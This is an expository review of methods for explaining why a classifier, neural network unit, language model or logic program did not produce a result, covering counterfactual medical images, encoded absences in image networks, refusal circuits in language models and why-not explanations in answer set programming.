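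The earlier approaches to counterfactual images mostly use a second network to draw the altered image. This one reuses pixel values that the classifier has already responded to, in the following steps:

1. Before any questions arrive, run ReX on a reference set of positive images, such as those in the training data, and store the explanations.
2. For a new negative image, find the positive image closest to it.
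3. Collect the pixel values in that image's stored explanation, remove duplicates and sort them.
4. Choose a place to edit. By default this is the middle of the stored explanation, but a clinician could pick the place herself.
5. Put a small rectangle there and move the pixel values inside it, step by step, towards the collected values, rerunning the classifier after each step.
6. If the class still hasn't changed when the image reaches a set distance from the original, try a larger rectangle.
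7. Once the class changes, smooth the edges of the edit if desired. If no rectangle works, return nothing.

The published algorithm checks the class before the smoothing but not after it, so anyone who uses the smoothing should run the classifier again on the final image.

Step 4 matters most for negative explanations. If the reference set contains all nine scans with a single bright cell, the nine-way tie returns for the all-dark nine-cell scan. A clinician can break the tie by choosing the centre, and she then sees how large and bright a change there would have been enough to alter the result.

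Exact ties are rare in real scans, but the default location is still questionable. Kelly and colleagues measure closeness by squared pixel differences over the whole image, so the closest positive scan may be close because the head has a similar outline or the slice is at a similar height. Its tumor may be far from the most suspicious part of the new scan. Running the method at many locations to find where the smallest change is enough to alter the result would be closer to the radiologist's approach. The experiments used only the default location, so it is unclear how well this would work.

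### How the counterfactual images performed

The brain scans consisted of 3,929 image slices from 110 patients with low-grade gliomas, a type of brain tumor, at five American institutions. The researchers used an existing network as the classifier, without retraining it, and it returned a negative result for 560 of the test images. The other dataset had 1,250 photographs of skin lesions, and 277 of its test images got a negative result.

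A counterfactual counted as a success if it changed the class and stayed within a given distance of the original. The distance limit is necessary because replacing most of the image nearly always changes the class. The researchers compared their method with two methods that use generative networks, and with simply pasting the nearest positive image's explanation onto the scan.

At fairly strict distance limits, the version that used complete explanations succeeded in 85 percent of cases on the brain scans and 67 percent on the skin photographs. The other methods did worse. With a looser limit, pasting and the two generative methods did better than this version on the skin photographs, but the changes were drastic. In the examples shown, pasting replaced the entire lesion, so the picture can't explain why the original lesion looked benign.

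One of the generative methods, a generative adversarial network, produced altered images that were far more alike than the originals. Kelly and colleagues take this as evidence that the network had learned a single shortcut for turning any image positive. A clinician could not tell this from a single altered image.

The measure of success favours Kelly and colleagues' own method, which searches for small changes, while the generative methods also try to make the result look realistic. They argue that for checking a classifier, an image close to the original is more useful than a realistic one. That is reasonable for an engineer but less clearly so for a clinician, as with the faint speckle. The researchers have not yet tested whether clinicians find the images useful, and list this as future work.

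The brain dataset also contains no scans of healthy people. Every negative slice came from a patient with a tumor, many from just above or below the tumor. This may make the classifier easier to push towards "tumor" than it would be on scans of healthy people.

### The choice of baseline

Both nito and the counterfactual method use ReX explanations, so any problem with how ReX covers pixels affects them too. ReX usually replaces the covered pixels with 0 after the image has been preprocessed for the network, when 0 doesn't necessarily correspond to black. Kelly, Chanchal and Blake note that virtually every altered copy therefore falls outside the range of images the classifier was trained on. They take it as a good sign that the classifiers still mostly gave sensible answers. But a classifier's response to a scan with blank blocks in it may be a poor guide to its response to a real one.

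Navaratnarajah, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *3D ReX*, show how much the value can matter. They extended ReX to three-dimensional scans and trained a network to separate 655 stroke patients from 581 healthy people. It was right on 97 percent of the 124 test scans. They then explained its "stroke" results with three different coverings:

| What covers the hidden regions | Result |
|---|---|
| The value 0 | The explanation lay close to the visible stroke damage or overlapped it |
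| Patches from a healthy person's scan | The explanation was in a different part of the brain |
| The average intensity of stroke patients' scans | No interpretable explanation |

Navaratnarajah and colleagues suggest that the healthy patches may show that the network relies on a more complex set of brain regions, which could lead to new biological insights. But the stroke scans came from one collection and the healthy scans from another, so the network may instead have learned to recognize differences between the collections. The researchers aligned all the scans to a common template to reduce such differences, but alignment only corrects for shape and position. They describe their evaluation as small, and it cannot show which explanation is right.

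If what covers a region changes the answer for a visible stroke, it matters even more for a clear scan. Covering healthy tissue with other healthy tissue should always leave the result at "no tumor", so the explanation would contain no regions. Covering it with something the classifier takes for a tumor would make almost every region seem essential. Setting it to 0 makes the answer depend on how the classifier treats blank blocks. Because none of these choices is neutral, anyone who reports such an explanation should state which one they used.

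Covering also ignores how tissue behaves. Chockler and colleagues defend treating pixels as independent, arguing that a classifier works on data and that hiding one pixel does not alter the next. This is true of the classifier's input, but a growing tumor can push aside the tissue around it, so a scan with only one patch changed is not what the same patient's scan would look like with a tumor.

### Gaps in the dataset, and tumors unlike those in it

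A template computed from a dataset can only reflect the tumors in that dataset. The counterfactual method has the same limitation because it takes its pixel values from the stored positive images. Kelly and colleagues say that if some patterns are rare in those images, the range of possible changes shrinks. They add that generative methods need even more data because these methods have to learn what whole images look like.

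In the seven-by-seven scan, the net works because a finding requires a two-by-two block of bright cells. If the classifier also reported a finding for two bright cells side by side, a bright pair in the top left corner would change the result while all nine cells of the net stayed dark. "These nine cells are dark" would then be a false explanation, though it would look just as convincing. Chockler and Halpern would space the net according to the smallest possible tumor, which is a fact about medicine rather than about the classifier. To explain the classifier, the spacing has to match the smallest pattern it responds to, which may be a speckle.

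A gap in the template can also reveal a flaw in the classifier. If the template does guarantee "no tumor" and leaves a gap large enough to hold a tumor, the classifier would miss any tumor there. This is probably the most valuable thing a template could show an engineer. It concerns the model in general, so it doesn't matter that the template was made without this patient's scan.

The hospital can query a proprietary classifier without knowing how it works, but nito's preprocessing also requires a dataset, and the manufacturer may not share the one it used for training. If the hospital uses its own scans instead, the template may reflect a different mix of patients and tumors.

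### Images outside medicine

Kelly and colleagues claim only that nito could be extended to other kinds of images. ReX has a good record on ordinary photographs, but there it explains objects that the classifier found. Chockler and Halpern suggest leaving out the sea when explaining why a seascape contains no cat, but their statement that this "seems doable in practice" is a guess.

A fixed template is harder to use with photographs. Brain scans share a layout, so the same position shows roughly the same part of the brain in every patient, but the middle of a photograph might show a sofa or a wave. A cat can also be almost any size in the picture. A typical photograph classifier also has no class that means "nothing found". If it labels a picture "seashore", "cat" is one of hundreds of other classes it could have output.

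## Finding what a network's internal units are missing

A photograph classifier that outputs "seashore" also computes a score for every other class, including "cat". An engineer with access to the network's internals can investigate what kept the "cat" score low, or do the same for any unit in the earlier layers. Hesse and colleagues developed two techniques for doing this in image classifiers. Researchers faced the same problem when they tried to explain why a language model did not decline to answer a question.

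A unit multiplies each number it receives from the previous layer by a weight and adds up the results. The total is its pre-activation. Many image networks then apply a rule called ReLU, which leaves positive totals unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

### How a unit encodes an absence

Let C be 1 if a concept is in the input and 0 if it is not, and let x be the rest of the input. By Hesse and colleagues' definition, a unit z encodes the absence of the concept in the context x if

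z(x, C = 1) < z(x, C = 0).

A "concept" here is any family of input patterns that have the same effect on the unit. People may recognize the family, for example as "spaniel snouts", but they don't have to. The definition applies to one context at a time, since a snout could lower a unit's activation in one picture and have no effect in another.

A unit that responds to a concept's absence needs a negative weight from a unit that detects the concept. It also needs a source of positive input to make it active when the concept is missing. This input can come from another concept, from an average over the previous layer, or from a bias, a constant that the unit adds to every total.

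For example, suppose a unit's pre-activation is 2a − 3b, where a is the output of a setter-fur detector and b is the output of a spaniel-snout detector.

| Picture | a | b | Pre-activation | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irish setter | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Dog with setter fur and a spaniel snout | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Spaniel | 0 | 1 | −3 | 0 |
| Seashore | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The unit is active only when there is setter fur and no spaniel snout. It is inactive for the mixed dog because the snout suppresses it, and for the seashore because there is no fur to activate it. After ReLU, the unit's value is 0 in both cases, so an engineer needs the pre-activation to tell them apart.

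### Attribution on pictures of other classes

One simple attribution method multiplies each value by the gradient, the rate at which the unit's total changes as that value rises. In the example, the fur detector scores 2a and the snout detector −3b. For the setter picture, these scores are 2 and 0, even though a snout would have switched the unit off.

The gradient for b is −3 even when b is 0, so looking at the gradient alone works if the engineer has already found the snout detector. It can fail if she starts from the pixels, because the detector usually has its own ReLU, and its total may be well below zero when there is no snout. Small changes to the pixels then leave the detector's output at 0, so the gradient through it is also 0.

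To find which absences support "Irish setter", Hesse and colleagues compute attributions for the "Irish setter" output on pictures of other classes. On the spaniel picture, b is 1 and the snout scores −3. They call this method non-target attribution. Ordinary attribution explains the target class on pictures of that class, where the concepts that suppress it are usually missing.

The drawback is that there can be many pictures and classes to combine. For a network with a thousand classes, the researchers suggest first finding the patches that least activate a channel (a group of units that apply the same weights at different positions), then computing attributions only on the images those patches came from. With 10 such images per channel, the average negative attribution was 178, compared with 112 for 10 random images. The random images also scored high, partly because they can contain suppressing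 concepts and partly because the attribution method is noisy.

### Searching for the lowest activation

Feature visualization explains a unit by finding the inputs that activate it most. For a unit that computes 2a − 3b, where a measures setter fur and b measures spaniel snouts, those inputs are pictures with setter fur and no spaniel snout. A person looking at them would see the fur but could not tell that the missing snouts also mattered.

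Hesse and colleagues therefore also search for the inputs that activate the unit least. The minimum is −3, for a picture of a spaniel snout (a = 0, b = 1). The search has to use the pre-activation, because after ReLU the mixed dog, the spaniel and the seashore all give 0. The result also needs care if the network uses a different activation function that lets negative values through, because a negative value could then mean that something is present, and the least activating picture would show that thing.

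Other researchers had already minimized activations, and one kind of adversarial attack computes the gradient for a class other than the correct one, much as non-target attribution does. Hesse and colleagues added the interpretation of these results as evidence about absences, and ran experiments to test it.

### Two networks simple enough to check

They first built a small network by hand to imitate the fly's motion detector. It receives two consecutive video frames and has one detector for each direction of motion. Its first output subtracts right-to-left motion from left-to-right motion, and its second output averages the two. For the first output, a standard attribution method and the most activating patch both showed only left-to-right motion. Non-target attribution gave right-to-left motion a negative score, and the least activating patch also showed that motion. For the second output,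 the lowest activation was zero, which correctly indicated that nothing suppressed it.

The next experiment is closer to a "nothing found" result. The researchers trained a two-layer network on 20,000 images, each with 8 to 12 coloured pixels on a black background. Half of the images also had one green pixel, and the network had to classify images by whether they had one. The "no green pixel" output averaged 0.22 on images without a green pixel and −0.11 after the researchers added one to those images.

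Standard attribution highlighted the red and blue pixels for the "no green pixel" output. These pixels supplied the positive input but did not distinguish the classes. Both new techniques identified the green pixel. They also showed that red pixels suppressed the "green pixel" output despite carrying no information about the class, so a network can encode an absence that is irrelevant to its task.

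This network has no bias, so a completely black image would make both of its outputs 0, and neither would be favored. A similar network for the nine-cell scan would need a bias to report "nothing found" when every cell is dark. The positive reason for that result would be the bias, which is a constant inside the network, so no attribution to the cells could show it.

### Pasting patches into photographs

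To see whether ordinary classifiers encode absences, Hesse and colleagues tested three networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. For each channel or unit in the last layer before the classification step, they took the 100 images that activated it most and pasted a patch of 48 by 48 pixels into a random corner. The average activations were:

| Network | No patch | Random patch | Least activating patch | Most activating patch |
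|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 2.98 | 2.68 | 0.94 | 3.88 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| ViT-B/16 | −0.14 | −0.18 | −0.24 | −0.17 |

Compared with random patches, the least activating patches had a statistically significant effect on all 512 channels of VGG19, 2,036 of 2,048 channels in ResNet-50 and 615 of 768 units in ViT-B/16. The effect was weaker in ResNet-50's middle layers than in its first and last blocks.

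These counts are less surprising than they look, because the definition requires only that some concept lowers the activation, and the researchers searched the whole validation set for the patches that lowered it most. Nearly any unit with a few negative weights should meet it. Whether the suppression affects the classifier's decisions is more important.

Researchers took every validation image that ResNet-50 classified correctly, found the channel that mattered most for the result, and pasted the eight patches that activated it least along the image's border. The class changed in 84 percent of cases, compared with 8 percent for random patches. But a patch showing a German shepherd also adds evidence for "German shepherd". When the researchers prevented any unit from becoming more active than it had been on the original image, the rates were 8.2 percent for the chosen patches and 3.5 percent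 for random ones. So suppression alone changes some decisions, but most of the 84 percent depended on what the patches added. The researchers consider 8.2 percent a conservative estimate because they chose the patches using only one channel.

The researchers also found that channels that respond to one kind of animal were often suppressed by patches showing closely related kinds. For instance, one channel that was important for "Border collie" had low activation for patches of Leonbergers, another dog breed. For the published pictures, they picked three of the eight patches by hand to make each channel's meaning clearer. The full sets for two of the channels were more mixed, so a short label such as "no Leonberger" leaves out some of what suppresses the channel.

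### A "not" that suppresses nothing

Some older methods describe units with the word "not". In 2020, Mu and Andreas published a method that labels a unit with a logical expression, such as "dog and not grass". It searches for the expression that best matches the regions where the unit is active across a set of images. "Not grass" means the unit is seldom active where there is grass.

Hesse and colleagues pasted in the concepts that these labels negated. In VGG19, the average activation was 2.51 with these concepts and 2.53 with random patches in the same channels. In ResNet-50, it was 0.15 in both cases. The negated concepts therefore did not suppress the units any more than random patches did. An engineer who reads the label "dog and not grass" should not say that grass kept the unit inactive.

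### Removing a shortcut based on an absence

The practical case for looking at absences comes from an experiment with photographs of skin lesions. In one public collection, many photographs of benign lesions also show a colourful patch stuck to the skin. Hesse and colleagues exaggerated this pattern by adding an artificial patch to every benign training image and to none of the malignant ones.

A known remedy penalizes the network during training if the patch contributes to the correct output, "benign". Hesse and colleagues extended the penalty to the patch's contribution to the "malignant" output on the same images. The accuracies on new images were:

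| Training | Patches on benign lesions only | No patches | Patches on malignant lesions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 99% | 51% | 2% |
| Penalty on "benign" | 92% | 77% | 41% |
| Penalty on both outputs | 89% | 81% | 59% |

With the penalty on "benign" alone, the network classified only 17 percent of malignant lesions correctly when they had a patch. It no longer relied much on the patch to support "benign", but it still relied on the absence of a patch to support "malignant". If a doctor had asked why the program did not report one of the misclassified lesions as malignant, the correct answer would have been that the photograph contained a patch. An engineer who checked only the attributions for "benign" could have missed this.

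Even with both penalties, the network misclassified 57 percent of the malignant lesions that had a patch, so Hesse and colleagues' conclusion that their strategy removes the bias is too strong. They base it on the network's 81 percent accuracy on images without patches, which equals that of a network trained on unbiased data. The method also requires someone to suspect the patch and mark where it is, and the researchers used unbiased images to choose the strength of the penalty. In this experiment, the method roughly doubled the computation required.

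### A negative score is only a lead

Hesse and colleagues caution that a negative non-target attribution does not by itself prove that a unit encodes an absence. Attribution methods are noisy, and this reading of a negative score assumes that whatever replaced the concept would not affect the unit. Suppose the example unit also has a weight of −5 from a third detector, c. For a dog with setter fur and a spaniel snout, the total is −1 and the snout scores −3. If removing the snout leaves something that activates c, the total falls to −3, so the unit becomes less active even though the removed concept had a negative score.

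The researchers checked their results by adding the concept, a patch, to photographs of malignant lesions. This lowered the "malignant" output from −0.06 to −0.73, which supports their interpretation. The total negative attribution rose from 927 to 1,469. Nearly two thirds of that total was present without the patch, so an engineer who saw only a lot of negative attribution could not have inferred that the patch was responsible. She would have to add or remove the suspected concept and rerun the network.

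### Whether counterfactuals can reveal an encoded absence

Hesse and colleagues also claim that counterfactual explanations "generally cannot explain neurons encoding absences". Their evidence is one test on the green-pixel network, using a counterfactual method that swaps regions between two images until the class changes. The method correctly picked out the green pixel, but it could not show whether the network relied on the pixel's presence, its absence, or both.

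The test supports their objection to swapping, but the claim is too broad. The definition of an encoded absence is itself a counterfactual, since it compares the same input with and without a concept. In the example, adding a spaniel snout to the setter picture and changing nothing else lowers the total from 2 to −1, which meets the definition. The green-pixel images are mostly black, so one can add a green pixel without covering a coloured one, as Hesse and colleagues did in their own check.

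A search that only adds content, like the search for pertinent negatives, can therefore find encoded absences if it also records how the unit's activation changes. Adding anything to a photograph also covers part of it, so pasting random patches of the same size in the same place gives some idea of how much the covering matters.

A counterfactual that reports only a change of class does have a real limitation, because it can't show which unit was responsible. Let g be 1 if there is a green pixel and 0 if not, and compare two networks that each output the class with the higher score:

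| | Score for "green" | Score for "no green" |
|---|---|---|
| Network A | 2g | 1 |
| Network B | 0 | 1 − 2g |

Networks A and B give the same answer as each other for every image. In network B, the "no green" output encodes the absence of green. In network A, that output is constant, and no output falls when a green pixel appears. But network A's decision depends on the absence of a green pixel just as much as network B's does.

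Explaining a unit is therefore not enough to explain a decision. Someone who examined only network A's "no green" output would find no encoded absence and might conclude that the missing pixel was irrelevant. They could avoid this mistake by explaining the difference between the scores for the fact and the foil, which is 1 − 2g in both networks.

That still would not solve the problem of the all-dark scan. Suppose the score for "nothing found" minus the score for "a finding" is 0.5 − (x₁ + … + x₉). Non-target attribution on nine other scans, each with a different bright cell, would give every bright cell a score of −1, so the nine cells would tie again. An engineer can use the technique to learn what kinds of pattern count against a negative result, but a clinician cannot use it to find which part of a particular scan came closest to changing that result.

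### Why a language model did not decline to answer

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied a clear case of suppression in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They approximated part of the model with a replacement made of 30 million units that are rarely active and often correspond to a recognizable concept. They call these units "features", although they are inside the model, not in the input. For a given prompt, an attribution graph shows how the active features influence one another and the output.

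The researchers asked the model which sport Michael Batkin plays, and it apologized and said it could find no record of him. The graph showed a group of "can't answer" features that become active in any conversation between a person and the assistant, so the model declines by default. When the researchers asked about Michael Jordan instead, features for known people and known answers suppressed the "can't answer" features, and the model answered "Basketball".

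The "can't answer" features work like the unit 2a − 3b, where a is 1 in a conversation with the assistant and b is 1 for a known person. With these illustrative numbers, the total is 2 for Batkin and −1 for Jordan. The model did not name a sport for Batkin, since nothing marked him as known, and it did not decline to answer about Jordan, since he was marked as known.

Lindsey and colleagues tested this by changing the features directly. When they activated the "known answer" features in the Batkin prompt, the model named a seemingly random sport. When they suppressed these features in the Jordan prompt, the model sometimes produced words that suggest uncertainty, such as "Hypothetical".

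The same mechanism may explain some false answers. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a well-known one that he did not write. Some of the features for known people and answers were weakly active, apparently because his name is familiar, and they suppressed the "can't answer" features. When the researchers inhibited these weakly active features strongly enough, the model declined to answer. This is a good negative explanation because it identifies what prevented the refusal and is supported by an experiment that removed it.

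The explanation is probably still incomplete. Activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model decline in the Jordan prompt, and the interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity. Lindsey and colleagues infer that they found only part of the mechanism. They also report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

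### Features that never appear in the graph

Attribution graphs have the same blind spot as attribution on the setter picture. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which applies them to a model that handles both images and text, defines the influence of a source s on a target t as

A = aₛ × w,

where aₛ is the source's activation and w is the weight of the connection. If the source is inactive, A is 0 whatever the weight. The graph contains only active features anyway, so an inactive one does not even appear with a score of 0.

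The problem matters most when researchers ask why a feature did not become active. In another case study, Lindsey and colleagues wanted to know why the model did not refuse a request sooner. They could not tell from their graph why the refusal circuit had stayed inactive, and they describe this as a general shortcoming of the method.

Someone who already suspects a particular feature can examine it directly, as the researchers did with the "can't answer" features in the Jordan prompt. They had found those features through the Batkin prompt, which activated them. Comparing the two prompts in effect answers one of Miller's bi-factual questions, "why did the model decline that time but not this time?" This kind of comparison narrows the search from millions of inactive features to the few that differ between two similar prompts, but it requires a similar prompt for which the model did what it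 failed to do here.

Researchers can also examine the weights, because a negative connection exists whether or not its source is active. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) notes that researchers usually name a feature after the texts that activate it most, which is the language-model version of feature visualization by maximization. It instead proposes predicting what the feature does from how its weights interact with other parts of the model, then disabling the feature to check the prediction. This can show what a feature is able to suppress, but researchers still have to look at the prompt to find out whether the suppression mattered there.

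### Why attention went elsewhere

Attention heads are components that carry information from one position in the text to another. The first attribution graphs also did not explain why a head attended to some earlier positions and not others. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) breaks each head's attention score down into contributions from pairs of features, one at each position. A negative contribution helps explain why the head did not attend to the earlier position.

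A head divides its attention among positions, so explaining why it attended to one word may require explaining why it did not attend to the others. The method gives the negative contributions for every position, but Kamath and colleagues could not yet pick out the important ones automatically, so someone has to look through them by hand.

In one example from Kamath and colleagues, the model answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. They found "concordance heads", which attend to "banana" when the colour fits, and "discordance heads", which attend to it when the colour doesn't. The combination of "banana" and "red" lowered the concordance heads' scores and raised the discordance heads' scores. Replacing "yellow" with "red" inside the calculation was enough to change the answer from "Yes" to "No".

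Changing "No" to "Yes" through the concordance heads took a stronger intervention than changing "Yes" to "No". Kamath and colleagues suggest that several checks may have to succeed before the model accepts a statement, while one clear mismatch is enough to reject it. If they are right, a single mismatch can explain why the model did not say "Yes", just as a single failed requirement explains why the loan applicant was turned down.

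### From suppressed features to the decision to answer

A language model can refuse a request because it lacks the information or because the request is harmful. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) compares the two kinds of refusal using matched prompts. It finds that they share a commitment to refuse, and that the features specific to each kind emerge sharply in the final layers. To explain why a model did not refuse, we may therefore need to determine whether the shared commitment was missing or something else overrode it.

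Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, study the whole decision to answer or refuse when a question has no answer or lacks necessary information. Just before a model produces its first word, they take the score of the most likely word to begin an answer and subtract the score of the most likely word to begin a refusal. If the result, which they call the margin, is zero or more, the model leans towards answering. The sign of the margin matched what the model then did in 97.6 percent of cases.

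Across ten models and three sets of questions, the margin favoured answering for 27 percent of the unanswerable questions. The margin was still lower on average for unanswerable questions than for answerable ones, so the models had some information about which questions were unanswerable. This leaves open why that information did not lead them to decline.

The margin is approximately a sum of contributions from the model's components, so Nguyen and colleagues could see what each one contributed. In one example, components in earlier layers shifted the margin towards answering and later ones partly reversed the shift, leaving it at +3.25. They then gave every component an adjustable gate that scales its output, and looked for the gates that mattered most for separating answerable from unanswerable questions. A median of 5.2 percent of components qualified. The researchers conclude that a commitment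 to answer builds up early, and that the later correction is often too weak to reverse it.

A small classifier that uses the activity of these components was 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the margin at deciding whether to answer. This supports the idea that the components carry useful information that the model partly loses when it adds up their contributions.

The evidence that the correction is only too weak is less convincing. When Nguyen and colleagues amplified the components they call "abstention-promoting", even by a factor of 1,000, the models' tendency to answer unanswerable questions stayed largely the same. If the correction only lacked strength, amplifying it should have helped more. The way the components were labelled may be part of the explanation. The procedure tends to close a component's gate if it adds more to the margin on unanswerable questions than on answerable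 ones, and the researchers call a component abstention-promoting if its gate stays closed. Such a component need not push towards declining on any particular question, so anyone explaining a single answer should check what the component contributed to it.

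## Explaining why a rule-based or logical system did not reach a conclusion

If a program made of explicit rules did not reach a conclusion, we can explain exactly why by going through each rule that could have produced it and naming the condition that blocked that rule. This is possible because someone wrote down all the rules, whereas nobody can list every way in which a language model's components might have combined to produce a refusal.

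### Two ways to get a loan

Suppose a lender's program approves an application under either of two rules. The applicant needs an adequate income and no fraud flag, or she needs a guarantor and a credit history. With ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or" and ¬ for "not":

approve = (income ∧ ¬flag) ∨ (guarantor ∧ history)

The program does not approve an applicant who has an adequate income, a fraud flag and a guarantor, but no credit history. Any set of her details that guarantees this result has to block both rules. Because her income is adequate and she has a guarantor, only the flag can block the first rule and only the missing history can block the second. Those two details are enough whatever her income and whether or not she has a guarantor, so the only sufficient set is "flag present, history absent".

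Removing the flag gets her approved under the first rule, and adding a credit history gets her approved under the second. These are the two smallest repairs, because every other change that would get her approved includes one of them.

The sufficient set is an abductive explanation, and each repair that contains no unnecessary change is a contrastive explanation in the narrow sense of an answer to "why not?". Every sufficient set contains at least one feature from every repair, as Geibinger, Jaakkola and colleagues note in *Why this and not that?* (2025). Otherwise, a repair could change the decision without changing any feature in the set, even though the set is supposed to guarantee that decision.

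A set that overlaps with every one of several other sets is called a hitting set. The abductive explanations are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the contrastive ones, and the contrastive explanations are the minimal hitting sets of the abductive ones. This is the duality between them, and anyone who has the full list of one kind can compute the other. For three refused applicants, the lists are:

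| Applicant | Sufficient sets for the refusal | Repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Income, flag, guarantor, no history | {flag, history} | {flag}; {history} |
| Income, flag, no guarantor, no history | {flag, guarantor}; {flag, history} | {flag}; {guarantor, history} |
| No income, flag, no guarantor, no history | {income, guarantor}; {income, history}; {flag, guarantor}; {flag, history} | {income, flag}; {guarantor, history} |

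For the second row, a tool that looks for the fewest changes would return only the repair to the flag. If the flag is accurate and permanent, the longer repair, a guarantor and a credit history, would help the applicant more.

The third row shows how quickly the number of sufficient sets can grow. If the lender had ten rules and an applicant failed two separate conditions of each, there would be ten repairs and 1,024 sufficient sets. By contrast, the all-dark nine-cell scan has more repairs than sufficient sets, with nine repairs of one cell each and a single sufficient set of all nine cells.

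### How a logic program accounts for a missing conclusion

In answer set programming, whose solutions are sets of conclusions called answer sets, the lender's program would be:

approve ← income ∧ not flag
approve ← guarantor ∧ history
income. flag. guarantor.

The last line lists the facts about the applicant. The word "not" stands for default negation, so "not flag" holds unless the program can derive "flag". Nothing in the program provides "history", so it counts as false. Treating whatever cannot be derived as false is called the closed-world assumption.

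To test whether a set of conclusions is an answer set, we delete every rule with a "not" condition that the set contradicts, drop the remaining "not" conditions, and derive everything that follows. The set passes if the result is exactly the same set. Here the flag eliminates the first rule and the second can't apply without a history, so the only answer set consists of income, flag and guarantor.

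*Answering the "why" in Answer Set Programming* (Fandinno and Schulz, 2018) surveys how researchers explain such results. One method, the off-line justification, is a graph that traces a conclusion back through the rules. For a false conclusion, the graph points to a minimal set of failed conditions that includes at least one from every rule that could have produced the conclusion, which is again a hitting set. For "approve", the failed conditions are "not flag" and "history", so the graph leads to the same two details as the sufficient set. It then shows that "not flag" fails because the flag is a stated fact, and "history" fails because no rule provides one.

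False conclusions may also justify one another in a circle. Suppose Ana counts as trusted if Ben is, and Ben counts as trusted if Ana is, with no other rules about them. Neither is trusted, and the justification for each is that the other is not. Off-line justifications forbid such circles for true conclusions, since otherwise the same two rules could justify trusting both Ana and Ben.

Sometimes the rules allow more than one conclusion. A program with the two rules "approve if not refer" and "refer if not approve" has two answer sets, one containing "approve" and the other "refer". An off-line justification of why "approve" is missing from the second set ends in a node labelled "assume". The label is accurate because the same rules also allow approval.

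Another approach, called LABAS, treats derivations as arguments that attack one another. It shows the facts and "not" conditions at the ends of a derivation but leaves out the steps between. LABAS can justify a true conclusion with one successful argument, but to explain why a conclusion is false, it shows why every argument for that conclusion fails.

This can leave out a reason, because an argument may start only from facts and "not" conditions. In the loan program, the flag defeats the argument for approval from income and "not flag". Nothing provides a history, so there is no argument through the guarantor rule, and LABAS returns only the flag. This would be an incomplete explanation to give the applicant, because adding a history would get her approved with the flag still in place. By the duality, the flag by itself therefore did not guarantee the refusal.

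### Whether a default needs a reason

Researchers disagree about whether to explain why a conclusion is false by default. Causal graph justifications, which Fandinno helped develop, assign a false conclusion the value 0, meaning "no cause", without further explanation.

The argument for this uses an example in which Suzy fires a gun, the bullet hits Billy, and he dies. A realistic program needs exceptions, possibly hundreds of them, such as wet gunpowder or a bulletproof vest. If each absent exception needed a justification, the explanation of Billy's death would consist mostly of things that did not happen. Fandinno and Schulz point out that people would not say he died because the gunpowder was not wet. This is the many absences problem in a logic program. Justifying absences can also take a lot of computation. In the survey's example of a light that stays on, the number of off-line and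 LABAS justifications grows exponentially with the number of moments at which nothing happens.

"No cause" can be a poor explanation of why a system did not reach a conclusion, as an example about James Bond shows. An enemy has drugged Bond's drink, and the drug will paralyse him unless he has taken an antidote that day. His employer gives him the antidote every day except on holidays. Today is not a holiday, and Bond is not paralysed. The explanation "no cause" leaves out the antidote, which prevented the paralysis. Cabalar and Fandinno later extended the causal approach to cover such cases. In their extension, the value for "paralysed" records that the drug would have paralysed him had it not been for the rule about the antidote.

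Billy's death happened, and the absent exceptions are background to it, whereas Bond's paralysis did not happen, and the exception was present. The loan applicant's missing history fits neither example, since it is a default that nothing brought about, yet it is half of the reason for her refusal. Leaving defaults unexplained is a sensible way to keep an explanation short when the outcome is positive, but when the outcome is negative, a default may be what the person needs to hear about.

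### Explaining a result by what would produce it

Damásio and others proposed why-not provenance in 2013, borrowing from database research, where provenance is a record of which data a query result came from. A missing result has no source data, so the method describes how someone could modify the program to obtain it. Each description lists facts or rules to keep, remove or add, and the method joins alternative descriptions with "or".

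For the refused applicant, the two alternatives are removing the fact "flag" and adding the fact "history", which are also her two repairs. Why-not provenance and off-line justifications therefore supply the two sides of the duality. Adding the fact "approve" would also reverse the refusal, but a useful explanation has to exclude that change.

Fandinno and Schulz note that why-not provenance discards the order in which rules apply. An applicant would learn which entries to change but not the steps that led from her file to the refusal. An auditor checking the program would probably prefer the graph.

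### "Not derived" is not the same as "false"

The program has no record of a credit history, but the applicant may still have one, for example from repaying loans for twenty years in another country. If so, the fix is to enter her existing record, and telling her to build up a history would be bad advice.

Answer set programming can distinguish "not history", which holds when the program cannot derive a history, from "¬history", which holds only if a fact or rule establishes that there is none. The choice also matters in the first rule, where "not flag" lets an applicant whose fraud check never ran pass as if she had been cleared, while "¬flag" would make her wait for the check.

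A program can lack rules as well as facts. If the lender's policy also accepts pledged savings but nobody wrote a rule for that, an explanation can correctly report that both rules are blocked even though the policy would have allowed the loan. The method lists every route in the program, but finding a missing one requires comparing the program with the policy.

Finally, a system may fail to produce a conclusion that its rules call for because part of it is broken. Bertossi (2026), in *Reconciling Consistency-Based Diagnosis with Actual-Causality-Based Explanations*, illustrates this with a small circuit. An And-gate receives 1 and 0, and an Or-gate combines its result with another 1. The output should be 1 but is 0. A fault in the And-gate alone would not account for this, because the other 1 should be enough to make the Or-gate output 1. Assuming that the Or-gate is faulty removes the contradiction,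 so that is the minimal diagnosis. Bertossi shows that the members of minimal diagnoses are the actual causes of the malfunction.

### Why one person and not another

Suppose the refused applicant has a friend who got the loan. The friend has the same income and guarantor and also has no credit history, but he has no fraud flag. Geibinger and colleagues formalize the question of why two such cases had different outcomes. They look for three statements: θ, which is true of the first case, θ′, which is true of the second, and χ, which is true of both. Together, θ and χ must guarantee the first outcome, and θ′ and χ must guarantee the second. The three statements should be as short as possible overall, with as much as possible of their content in χ.

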